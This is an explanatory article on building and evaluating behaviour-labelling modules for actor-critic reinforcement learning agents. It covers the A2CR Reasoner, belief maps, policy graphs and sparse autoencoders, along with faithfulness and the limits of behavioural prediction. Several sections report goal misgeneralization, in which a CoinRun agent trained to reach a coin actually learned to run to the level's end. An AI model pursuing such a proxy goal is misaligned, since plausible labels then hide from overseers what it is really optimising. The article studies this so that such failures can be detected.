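# Behaviour-labelling modules for actor-critic reinforcement learning: how to build, check and evaluate them

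## What a behaviour-labelling module is and the agent it attaches to

A behaviour-labelling module is a component that a developer adds to a learning agent to sort the agent's behaviour into categories a person can read. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that lead to more reward. Suppose such an agent is playing the video game Super Mario Bros, and Mario jumps towards a mushroom. The agent outputs only a button press. The labelling module outputs a purpose for the jump, "Breakout", which roughly means that the action brings a large gain and a large change of scene. Guo, Yu and colleagues show a similar game frame, with a mushroom on the screen, in *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023). Their module labels it "Breakout", and a map of the pixels that matter for that label highlights only the area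 with the mushroom.

Most people would accept that explanation. Judging whether it is true takes some knowledge of what the agent computes when Mario jumps.

### How an actor-critic agent learns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives a state (a description of its current situation), picks an action, and then receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number. In the Mario experiments, the state is a small stack of recent screen images and the action is one of twelve button combinations.

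Whoever sets up the task chooses the reward. In the software package that Guo and colleagues used, the default reward is the distance Mario moved to the right in that step, minus a penalty for each tick of the game clock and minus 15 if he dies, with the total clipped to between −15 and 15 (*Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, PyPI). Mushrooms and coins earn nothing. Guo and colleagues mention no change to this reward.

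The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so later rewards have to count too. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total from step t onwards, called the return, as

return = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

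An actor-critic agent learns two functions. The actor is the network that computes the policy, which gives each available action a probability in the current state. The critic is the network that estimates the value of a state, meaning the return to expect from there if the agent keeps following its present policy. In practice the two networks share many of their layers, and Mnih and colleagues shared all but the output layers.

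Their algorithm, A3C, runs several copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy updates the shared networks without waiting for the others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020) describes advantage actor-critic, or A2C, as the synchronous variant of A3C. The Mario experiments use an A2C agent.

Both of its networks learn from one quantity, the temporal-difference error (TD error):

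TD error = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate of the value of state s. Suppose this estimate is 10 for the state before Mario jumps and 12 for the state after, and the reward for the jump is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of the new state is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8. The TD error is 14.8 − 10 = 4.8, which is how much better the jump turned out than the critic's estimate.

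A2C treats this number as the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would get from that state on average. The actor then makes actions with a positive TD error more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It does this by computing a score for each action and converting the scores into probabilities. If it had given the jump a probability of 0.25, the update raises the jump's score in proportion to 4.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.6, and lowers every other action's score in proportion to 4.8 times that action's probability. If the jump had killed Mario instead, for a reward of −15 and no future reward, the TD error would have been −15 − 10 = −25, and the same rule would have made the jump much less likely.

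The critic learns by reducing its loss, the squared TD error, which is 23.04 in the example. Its update moves the estimate for the first state from 10 towards 14.8. Moving it a tenth of the way would give an estimate of 10.48 and a squared error of 18.66.

The full A2C loss in Guo and colleagues' algorithm adds a weighted critic loss to the actor loss and subtracts a weighted entropy term. Entropy measures how evenly the actor spreads its probabilities, and rewarding it keeps the agent from settling too early on one way of playing. The algorithm listing in their paper is the version to implement, because the update formulas in the running text have the opposite sign and would make good actions less likely.

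The TD error depends on the next state, so it can't be computed until the step is over. A label that uses the TD error therefore describes a step the agent has already taken.

### What the two networks leave unexplained

After the jump, an observer with full access to the agent has twelve probabilities from the actor and one number per state from the critic, but can't tell from these what the jump was for. A TD error of 4.8 could mean that the jump went better than predicted because of the mushroom, because it cleared a pit, or because it moved Mario to the right. The calculation is the same in each case.

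Muzhe Guo, Feixu Yu, Tian Lan and Fang Jin of George Washington University published A2CR (Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner) in 2023 in an attempt to fill that gap. A2CR keeps the actor and critic of A2C and adds a third network, the Reasoner. The Reasoner takes the pixel-by-pixel difference between two successive frames and assigns the step to one of four categories, based on how much the agent gained and how much the scene changed: "Breakout" (large gain, large change), "Self-improvement" (large gain, small change), "Hovering" (small gain, small change) and "Prospect" (small gain, large change, as when the agent takes a risk that may bring gains later). Guo and colleagues tested A2CR on eight maps of Super Mario Bros. They hope the module will help people understand and trust such agents, and so help put the agents to practical use.

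Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and first sorts methods by what they explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour, or a single action. A labelling module such as the Reasoner explains single actions, though counting its labels over an episode also gives a rough summary of the sequence.

Saulières also keeps the usual division between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy designed to be readable, such as a set of rules. A post-hoc explanation comes after the agent is trained and doesn't change its training. A2CR fits neither description well, because the Reasoner learns during the agent's training but the policy stays opaque.

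### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), whose terms are now used well beyond NLP, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, and that the decision it explains need not be correct.

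Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that writes justifications for another program's decisions, having learned from justifications that people wrote. Its output will tend to sound right because it learned to imitate human justifications, but nothing guarantees that the output is connected to the decision. The same would be true of a labelling module that learned only from human annotations of gameplay.

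An actor-critic agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows that a label can be plausible but wrong about the agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The agent learned to dodge the obstacles and reach the coin reliably, and anyone watching would have labelled a run "going for the coin". When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The label had therefore been wrong throughout training, even though it looked plausible.

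*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same outcome. A casual observer may miss the error even after the coin has moved, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than coin-seeking, could plausibly account for the difference.

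The training levels matter as much as the footage when judging whether a label is true of an agent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it wherever it was. So two agents can behave almost identically on ordinary levels even though the label "going for the coin" is false of one and largely true of the other.

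The mushroom is less clear. The default reward gives the agent nothing for collecting it, which counts against "he wants the mushroom". But a mushroom makes Mario bigger and lets him survive a hit, so an agent could learn to seek mushrooms because they help it travel further. Or the agent may be jumping only to move right. We can't tell which reading is correct from the highlighted pixels, because Guo and colleagues computed the map from the Reasoner. The map shows what mattered for the label, and the actor may have responded to something else in the frame.

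If people cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one by looking, asking them does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion, arguing that anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it fails, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough to be useful for this agent in these situations. Their definition has lasted better than any way of measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the definition and says that validating faithfulness is still an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose results can change with the task and the model.

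### What a label can describe

How faithful a label is also depends on what it claims, and the same few words can make three quite different claims.

A label may describe an event in the game, such as "reached the end wall" or "the screen changed a lot and the reward was high". A log of the game is enough to check such a label.

A label may instead describe what the agent's networks represent, which has to be determined by examining the networks rather than the log. Langosco and colleagues averaged the output of their CoinRun agent's critic over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimated value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An accurate label would therefore describe the critic as rating the end of the level highly, not the coin.

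A label may instead describe an aim, meaning what the agent was trying to do. Langosco and colleagues offer a workable definition. They call the reward that an agent appears to be optimising its behavioural objective, as distinct from the reward it was trained on. They trained a CoinRun agent to get a coin, but its critic came to value the end wall. To find the agent's objective, they made that wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases, so its objective appeared to be moving right.

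The label "Breakout" mixes these claims. Guo and colleagues compute it from the change on the screen and the reward, which are events, and from the rise or fall in the critic's estimate, which is internal to the agent. They then call the result the purpose of the action, which is a claim about an aim. The CoinRun agent shows how that could go wrong. The critic's estimate fell as the agent left the permeable wall behind, so a label computed in A2CR's way would probably have switched from a high-gain category to a low-gain one, even though the actor had not changed what it was doing.

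Guo and colleagues infer a purpose from the measurements by assuming that every action the agent takes is rational. This assumption is false for some agents. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than from an arbitrary policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that walked competently to where the goal used to be. It was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. The second policy has no aim from those other starting positions, so any purpose a module reported there would be false. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for a game the size of Super Mario Bros the evidence about aims has to come from interventions like the permeable wall.

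## Deciding between a built-in module and explanation after training

A developer who wants behaviour labels can train a labelling module alongside the agent, as Guo and colleagues did with A2CR, or explain the agent after training. Often only the second option is available, because the agent already exists and nobody will retrain it. When both are possible, the choice should depend on what the developer wants the labels to describe. Some facts about an agent are lost unless someone records them during training, but many of the labels people want don't depend on such facts.

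### What each route needs

Building in a module requires control of the training run. In attention-based explanation, for example, part of the agent's own network learns which regions of the screen to weight as the rest of the network trains. Zuo, Khan and colleagues point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that such a method can't explain an agent that has already been trained without it. Their alternative, VisionMask, is a network that learns to draw saliency maps (pictures marking the pixels behind an action) for a trained agent. They tried it on a Super Mario Bros. agent that someone else had trained and published.

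VisionMask leaves the agent unchanged, but developers need a working copy of the agent's network to train VisionMask, rather than just a recording of play. The training procedure hides parts of a frame, feeds the masked frame to the agent and sends gradients back through the agent's frozen network. Other post-hoc methods need less access to the agent. Saulières separates model-specific methods, which depend on the type of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box and can work from its observed behaviour.

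A built-in module adds computation to every training step, even if nobody later reads the labels, whereas a post-hoc method adds none until somebody wants an explanation. The post-hoc method may then need the agent to play many new episodes.

A bigger difference in practice is when the categories are chosen. A built-in module usually needs them before training starts, when the developer knows least about what the agent will end up doing. The Reasoner in A2CR has four categories and no "none of these" option, so it assigns every behaviour to one of the four, even if none fits. Someone explaining an agent after training can watch it before choosing categories, and can change them later.

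Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining trained networks directly. They say that designs with built-in readability are rigid, often reduce performance, and miss behaviour that emerges when several agents interact. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own. The performance objection applies to agents that have to act through readable parts, as in bottleneck designs. It doesn't apply to a separate network, which sends the agent no gradient and so can't make it play worse.

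### Why a value doesn't show what the agent expects

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give the best reason for using a built-in module. They want to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the future states that the agent's value estimates were based on when it chose the action. They offer a proof that nobody can recover this outcome after ordinary training.

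Yau and colleagues use Q-learning agents, which learn a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then choosing the highest-valued action at every later step. The critic in A2C instead learns one value per state, but they note that their reasoning also applies to state values.

The proof uses a tiny decision problem. The agent starts at a fork and moves up or down, for no reward, into an upper or lower state. There, moving in the same direction again gives a reward of 2, and moving in the other direction gives 1. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting.

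The best return through either the upper or the lower state is 0 + 2 = 2, so the value of the fork is 2. An analyst who has only that number can't tell which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any problem with more than one optimal policy.

The loss is easier to see if a corridor leads to the fork. The corridor's value is also 2, whether the agent learned it only from upper routes, only from lower routes or from a mixture. Exact ties are probably rare in a game like Super Mario Bros., but many different futures can still add up to the same value.

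The proof covers less than the theorem's wording suggests, though. It shows that the value doesn't determine the route, but an analyst usually has more than the value. With an actor-critic agent, the analyst can read the actor's action probabilities. If "up" has a probability of 0.95 at the fork, the agent will probably go up. An analyst who has the game can also run the agent from the fork a thousand times and count how often it takes each route. The theorem doesn't exclude post-hoc methods that query the policy or simulate the environment, so the paper's conclusion that no post-hoc method could generate such explanations is too strong if the question is where the agent will go.

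The case for a built-in module is stronger for the narrower question of what the value estimates were based on. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early. A record of its expectations, kept during training, showed that it did so because it overestimated how often it would go bust after drawing. Simulated play would have revealed the early stopping but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

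### Recording the expected future during training

Yau and colleagues keep that record in what they call a belief map, which the agent learns alongside its values. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) is a grid with one entry for every state-action pair in the problem. The entry is the number of times the agent can expect to pass through that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The two update rules are

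Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α·[1(s, a) + γ·H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest value there, α is the learning rate, and 1(s, a) is a grid with a 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The second rule is the same as the first, except that 1(s, a) replaces the reward to mark the visit. For an agent like A2C, which learns the value of its own policy, the rule would use the actor's next action instead of a*.

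Now let R be a grid that lists the reward for every state-action pair. Multiplying each entry of the belief map by the matching reward and adding up the products gives the value:

sum of H(s, a) × R over all pairs = Q(s, a)

The proof is by induction. Before training, both tables contain only zeros, so the two sides are equal. Each update then replaces Q(s, a) with a mixture of its old value and r + γ·Q(s′, a*), and replaces H(s, a) with the same mixture of its old grid and 1(s, a) + γ·H(s′, a*). Multiplying the new grid by R turns the visit mark into r and the next state's map into the next state's value. If the two sides were equal before the update, they are therefore equal after it. (One line of the published proof leaves out γ, but the update rule includes it.)

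The fork is a good check. In this example, α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the tables start empty, and the agent goes up twice in a row.

On the first pass, Q(fork, up) stays at 0 because the move earns nothing and all later values are still 0. Its map gets 0.5 at (fork, up), where the reward is 0, so the map entry times the reward is also 0. The agent then goes up from the upper state and earns 2. Q(upper, up) becomes 1, and its map gets 0.5 at (upper, up), so the map entry times the reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the Q-value.

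On the second pass, Q(fork, up) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.5. The map for (fork, up) now has 0.75 at (fork, up) and 0.25 at (upper, up). Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which matches the Q-value, as it should.

After many passes over both routes, the map for "up" has one visit to (fork, up) and one to (upper, up), while the map for "down" has one visit to (fork, down) and one to (lower, down). Both maps give a value of 2, so the values alone don't distinguish the two routes, but the maps do.

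However, a developer who checks only the identity could accept a false map. Suppose the map for "up" wrongly listed a visit to (lower, down) in place of (upper, up). It would still multiply out to 2, because the two pairs give the same reward. The map is trustworthy because it went through exactly the same updates as the values.

The guarantee also requires that each state-action pair has a fixed reward and that both tables start at zero. Blackjack doesn't meet the first condition because the dealer's hand is uncertain, so Yau and colleagues added four end states, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. If the map starts with random entries, the identity fails at first, though the map eventually converges to the true visit counts.

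Deep networks start from random weights, so the first step of the induction fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative when they used networks on a pole-balancing task and on a game in which a taxi collects a passenger. They also compared the maps for the best and second-best moves of a taxi agent that used tables. The maps showed two different routes that were equally good, so the fork problem can occur in an ordinary task.

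The network for a belief map grows quickly with the number of states. Yau and colleagues divided pole balancing into 162 states. Going by the layer sizes they give, the value network has about 67,000 weights and the belief map network has about 4 million, some sixty times as many. A game played from screen images has far too many states to list in a grid. For such cases, Yau and colleagues suggest learning the map over a small set of human concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

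That version would be a labelling module, with labels such as "heading for a mushroom". It would bring back the problem of choosing categories in advance, and the identity would hold only if the reward depended solely on the chosen concepts and the action.

The theorem is a reason to build in a module whose labels describe the future that the agent's value estimates are based on. None of this supports building in A2CR's own labels, because anyone with the finished agent and the game can compute the measurements behind them after training.

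Two papers give more general reasons for building the module in. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) argues that post-hoc methods try to extract information from architectures that weren't designed for it, and proposes agents with separate modules for answering particular queries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful argument about language models. It accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but points out that nothing guarantees they will, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction and doesn't create readable variables that are coupled to the prediction.

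That argument is fair, but it favours bottleneck designs, in which the agent computes its action from the labels. It doesn't support a module like the Reasoner, because the actor never uses the Reasoner's labels, so they aren't coupled to the action either.

### Explaining an agent that already exists

Explanation after training has the advantage that it can be applied to an agent already in use. Training a second agent with a belief map would explain only the second agent, however good the built-in module was. Yau and colleagues warn that intentions may not carry over from one agent to another, even after similar training. In the fork problem, for example, one training run could settle on the upper route and the next on the lower.

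*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step method for explaining an agent's behaviour from only a record of states and actions. The method doesn't use the agent's weights or its reward function. It was applied to Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup.

1. Record the agent playing. They used 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each.
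2. Describe every state by a few readable facts, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. Treat states with the same description as one state, and count how often each action leads from one to another. The result is the policy graph.
3. Have a person propose desires. A desire is a type of state plus an action to take there. For "deliver soup", the agent is holding soup in front of the serving area, and the action is to interact with it.
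4. For each state, add up the probabilities of all the paths on which the agent goes on to fulfil the desire. This total is the strength of the intention. If the agent has a 0.8 chance of reaching the serving area with soup and then delivers it with probability 0.9, the intention is 0.72.
5. Attribute the intention to the agent wherever the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Two numbers then measure how well the proposed desires fit: the share of time in which the agent has any attributed intention, and how often it fulfils an intention once it has one. Increasing the threshold generally raises the second number but lowers the first.

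At a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In another kitchen layout, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only 15% of the time, because they were apparently idle for most of the game. The first agent's partner couldn't reach the pot or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires fitted it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires for this partner, such as putting an onion on the counter. With explanation after training, that takes a new calculation on the old recordings, whereas a built-in module would have to learn the new category.

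Gaps in the labels can be useful too. In one run, an agent had no recognisable intention for about 80 steps, and inspection showed that it was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

The descriptions of the states need as much care as the desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built copies of their agents that chose actions using only the graph. In one layout, according to the published figures, the pair's average reward fell from about 108 to zero with a copy whose state descriptions left out the partner's position. When the descriptions included it, the copy did about as well as the original.

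High scores can also mislead. An agent that pressed buttons at random appeared very reliable at fulfilling its intentions, because in a few cramped positions almost any sequence of moves fulfils a desire. In one layout, the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those positions, which showed that the high score did not reflect its behaviour overall.

It would be harder to detect that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal. In a policy graph of its training levels, "get the coin" would score very high on both measures, because "intention" here means only the probability of an outcome.

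A developer who has the agent's weights can examine its internals instead. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, using a small transformer trained first to imitate program-generated moves and then with A2C. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the two rules differ for every shape. The agent must infer which rule applies from whether the game accepts its moves.

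Tan and colleagues froze the trained agent and fitted a sparse autoencoder to its saved internal states. This second network rewrites each internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and learns to reconstruct the original from the list. They also trained it to predict the agent's action scores from the same list. Ideally, each number, or feature, will respond to one thing a person can name.

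The researchers tested eight concepts, namely the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent could choose. They selected a feature for a concept if the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. Recall is the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected feature was active. Group precision is the share of decisions with at least one active selected feature in which the concept was present.

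| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Features that are each at least 80% precise can have a joint precision of 0.617, because their correct detections can overlap while their mistakes fall on different decisions. Suppose two features are each active in ten decisions, of which the same eight involve a circle. Each feature is 80% precise. If their mistakes don't overlap, at least one feature is active in twelve decisions, and only eight of those involve a circle, so their joint precision is 67%. Adding more features adds more mistakes. For the buckets, the features caught every case, but nearly half of the decisions they flagged went to some other bucket.

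These would therefore be poor labels, even though the concepts were easy. The chosen shape and bucket are the agent's action, which anyone can read off the board. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their two rules are closely related and that their evidence from individual episodes is qualitative.

One feature was most active at the start of episodes, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. The move succeeded about half the time, which is consistent with the agent trying out one rule before it knew which applied. A module with fixed categories could not have found this behaviour, because nobody had defined a category for it in advance.

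Poupart and colleagues support explanation after training but acknowledge that it can mislead. They list known failures of saliency maps and other methods that produce illusions of understanding, and say that claims should be modest because there is no true explanation to compare the results with.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

Knowing an agent's aim is useful mainly for predicting what it will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much of this an observer could infer from behaviour, even under generous assumptions. The agent is assumed to have an internal model of the world and always pick the action that the model rates best. The model is assumed to be exactly right about the effect of every action in the training environment. The observer sees the actions, the circumstances and the outcomes.

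In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Someone then wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which puts all of them at that level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit everything the observer saw in training. In the first, treatment B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the second, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The AI would choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, and the observer can't tell which it has.

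The limits can be calculated. In training, giving everyone treatment B would produce patients who were at that blood-pressure level and did well in 40% of cases, against 20% for treatment A. The smallest advantage that the AI could believe B to have among the new patients is

0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

where 0.6 is the share of training patients who were not at that level. The largest is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the range runs from negative to positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The more often the new circumstances already occurred in training, the narrower the range gets.

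By the same calculation, an observer of the original CoinRun agent could infer nothing about what it would do if the coin were moved from its usual place. The coin was never moved during training, so the share of unseen circumstances is 1 and the range covers every possibility.

The guarantee weakens further when the assumptions are relaxed. Suppose the AI pursues an internal goal, and the observer knows only that this goal is met in at least 90% of the cases with a good outcome. The guaranteed lower limit in the medical example then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the goal relates to the outcome, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value. Bellot and colleagues also show that if the environment changes in an unspecified way, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. Nor can an observer tell from behaviour whether the agent regards its own decisions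 as fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have fared the same.

These limits apply to predicting an agent's choices in a changed environment. They don't prevent anyone from labelling what it ordinarily does, or apply to an analyst who can examine the network. Observing the agent in several different environments makes these limits less severe, which is why Langosco and colleagues learned so much from moving the coin and making the wall permeable.

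A built-in module also can't distinguish between goals that always coincide in its training data. For example, a belief map trained on the original CoinRun levels would always record visits to the coin and the end wall together, so it couldn't show which of the two the agent was heading for.

### Which route suits which situation

The choice matters less when the module is a separate network, because such a network sends nothing back to the agent and so does not affect how the agent learns. A developer who saves the frames, rewards and critic's estimates during training can train the network on that log later and should get much the same labels. This is close to a post-hoc method, and it lets the developer change the categories and retrain the network without altering the agent.

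The log must include the critic's estimates at each step, because the critic keeps changing. A million greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels take about 7 gigabytes uncompressed, so storage is manageable. The main remaining reason to train a separate network live is to have the labels while the agent is still learning.

| Situation | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is already in use, or someone else trained it | After training | A retrained agent may expect different outcomes |
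| Only a log of states and actions is available | After training, with a policy graph | The method needs neither the network nor the reward function |
| Nobody knows yet which categories will fit | After training, or a separate network trained on a log | The categories can change while the agent stays the same |
| The label describes an event, such as a large gain | Either | A log contains the event |
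| The label describes the future that the agent's values rest on | Built in | The finished values don't show it |
| The developer wants labels while the agent is learning | Built in | Later labels come too late |
| The label claims an aim that should hold in new situations | Either, with interventions | Ordinary training levels can't separate aims that always coincide |

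## Choosing the categories and producing the labels

Whichever route a developer takes, somebody has to choose the categories and decide how to assign one to each step. Guo and colleagues use a formula for both. It defines four categories from two measurements, and a program uses it to label every training step, so nobody has to annotate any play. A training label produced by a formula or rule like this is called a pseudo-label.

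### How A2CR computes a label

The recipe assumes that every action is rational and that agents are "lazy", meaning that they stay in stable surroundings unless something such as a reward draws them out. Together, these assumptions make it possible to infer an action's purpose from measurements. If the scene changes a lot, a lazy agent must have had a reason to move, and if the move brought little immediate benefit, a rational agent must expect the benefit later.

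The assumption that the agent is lazy is doubtful for Mario, because the agent earns its default reward by moving away from its current position. Training also rewards entropy. Guo and colleagues found that an entropy weight between 0.1 and 0.3 helped the agent finish levels, but they set it to 0.5 to get more varied behaviour and more failures to study.

The first measurement is the total gain:

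G = w·(v′ − v) + (1 − w)·r

Here v and v′ are the critic's estimates for the states before and after the action, r is the reward, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward is the direct gain, and the rise in the critic's estimate is the indirect gain. A2CR sets w to 0.5, so the two gains count equally.

The second measurement, state exploration or S_e, is how much the picture changed. Simply subtracting one frame from the next would exaggerate the change whenever the camera scrolls, because every object would seem to have moved. The program therefore works out how far the picture shifted, using a method called phase correlation:

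1. Fade both frames towards their edges, so that the borders don't distort the result.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each frame, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. Shifting a picture leaves the strength of each wave alone and changes only its phase, meaning where its peaks fall.
3. Combine the two transforms so that only the differences in phase remain, and transform back. Ideally this gives a blank picture with one bright point, whose position is the shift.

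In Super Mario Bros. the vertical shift was always zero. The program lines up the two frames and adds three numbers: one for the difference between the frames where they overlap, one for the strip that scrolled out of view and one for the strip that scrolled into view. Each number is a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

The norm measures a real difference between the frames where they overlap, but in the two strips outside the overlap it measures only brightness. If an 84-by-84 frame scrolls by two pixels, the new strip has 168 pixels. Its norm is about 518 if every pixel has a brightness of 40, and about 2,592 if every pixel is at 200. Scrolling past bright sky therefore counts as more exploration than scrolling past a dark wall.

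To turn the two measurements into categories, the program keeps a pool of the latest 1,000 steps and averages G and S_e over a random half of it. A step gets a 1 for gain if its G is at or above the average G, and a 1 for change if its S_e is at or above the average S_e.

| Code (gain, change) | Category | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Breakout | Entering a new level, defeating opponents |
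| (1,0) | Self-improvement | Collecting gold, equipment or experience |
| (0,0) | Hovering | Standing still, going back over known ground |
| (0,1) | Prospect | Attacking early, taking a dangerous step to explore |

Suppose the averages are 1.8 for G and 1,200 for S_e. Mario makes a jump that takes the critic's estimate from 10 to 12 and earns a reward of 4, with an S_e of 900. Then

G = 0.5 × (12 − 10) + 0.5 × 4 = 3

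The gain is above average and the change is below it, so the code is (1,0) and the label is "Self-improvement".

Later, Mario runs into a stretch full of enemies. The critic's estimate falls from 10 to 9, the reward is 1 and S_e is 1,500. Now

G = 0.5 × (9 − 10) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

The gain is below average and the change is above it, so the code is (0,1) and the label is "Prospect".

In this case the critic predicts less future reward than it did one step earlier, which fits poorly with "prospect", a label that is supposed to mean the agent may be preparing for a later benefit. If the run had prepared a benefit, a well-trained critic would probably have raised its estimate, and G would have counted the rise as a gain. The formula can give the same label to a step where the agent is taking a risk whose payoff the critic hasn't learned to predict and to a step where things went badly while the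 screen was scrolling.

### What "high gain" measures

G resembles the TD error, and with w = 0.5 the two have an exact relationship that the paper doesn't mention. The TD error is r + γ·v′ − v. Adding (1 − γ)·v′ to it gives r + v′ − v, which is twice G. So

G = ½ × TD error + ½ × (1 − γ) × v′

With a discount factor of 0.9, the jump has a TD error of 4.8, and the formula gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, as before.

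With an exact critic, the TD error averages zero in every state because the critic's estimate is already the average outcome. The average gain in a state then comes entirely from the other term, which depends on the next state's value and not on whether the action was a good choice.

This can reverse the expected labels. Suppose Mario makes a slightly poor move on open ground, with a TD error of −1, and reaches a state worth 60. His gain is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. If he makes a good move in a dangerous spot, with a TD error of +1, and reaches a state worth 20, his gain is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the average gain is 1.8, the poor move is labelled high gain and the good move low gain.

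A larger discount factor γ doesn't solve the problem. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes (1 − γ) ten times smaller, but it can also make the values about ten times larger because they add up rewards over a longer future. The product (1 − γ)·v′ is the average reward per step that the critic predicts from the next state onwards, with earlier rewards weighted more heavily.

A developer who wants a label to mean "this action was better than usual" should therefore apply the threshold to the TD error itself. G is better suited to a label that means "things are going well".

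### Why the threshold causes trouble

Comparing each step with recent play lets the labels adapt as the agent reaches new parts of the game, but it also makes a step's label depend on the other steps in the pool. The average gain tends to rise as the agent improves. Once it passes 3, the jump in the example loses its high-gain mark and becomes "Hovering", even if the reward and the critic's estimates are unchanged. A chart showing less "Self-improvement" late in training could mean that the agent has changed or only that the threshold has risen.

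The pool is also short, because four copies of the agent collect the data and 1,000 steps is about 250 from each. Taking a random half adds a little more noise. If the standard deviation of G in the pool is 3, the threshold will typically move by about 0.1 from one draw to the next, enough to change the label of a step close to it.

An average is a poor dividing line when a few steps are extreme. Suppose 99 steps each have a gain of 2, and on one step Mario dies, with a reward of −15 and a fall in value from 60 to 0. That step's gain is −37.5, which pulls the average down to about 1.6, so all 99 ordinary steps count as high gain.

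Something similar may have happened in World 1, where the trained Reasoner labelled 81% of steps "Breakout" and another 9% "Self-improvement". If those labels are right, 90% of steps had an above-average gain, which is possible only if some of the others were far below average. Guo and colleagues describe a "Breakout" as noteworthy progress, such as reaching a milestone, but 81% of steps can't all be milestones. "More gain and more change than the recent average" would be a more accurate name.

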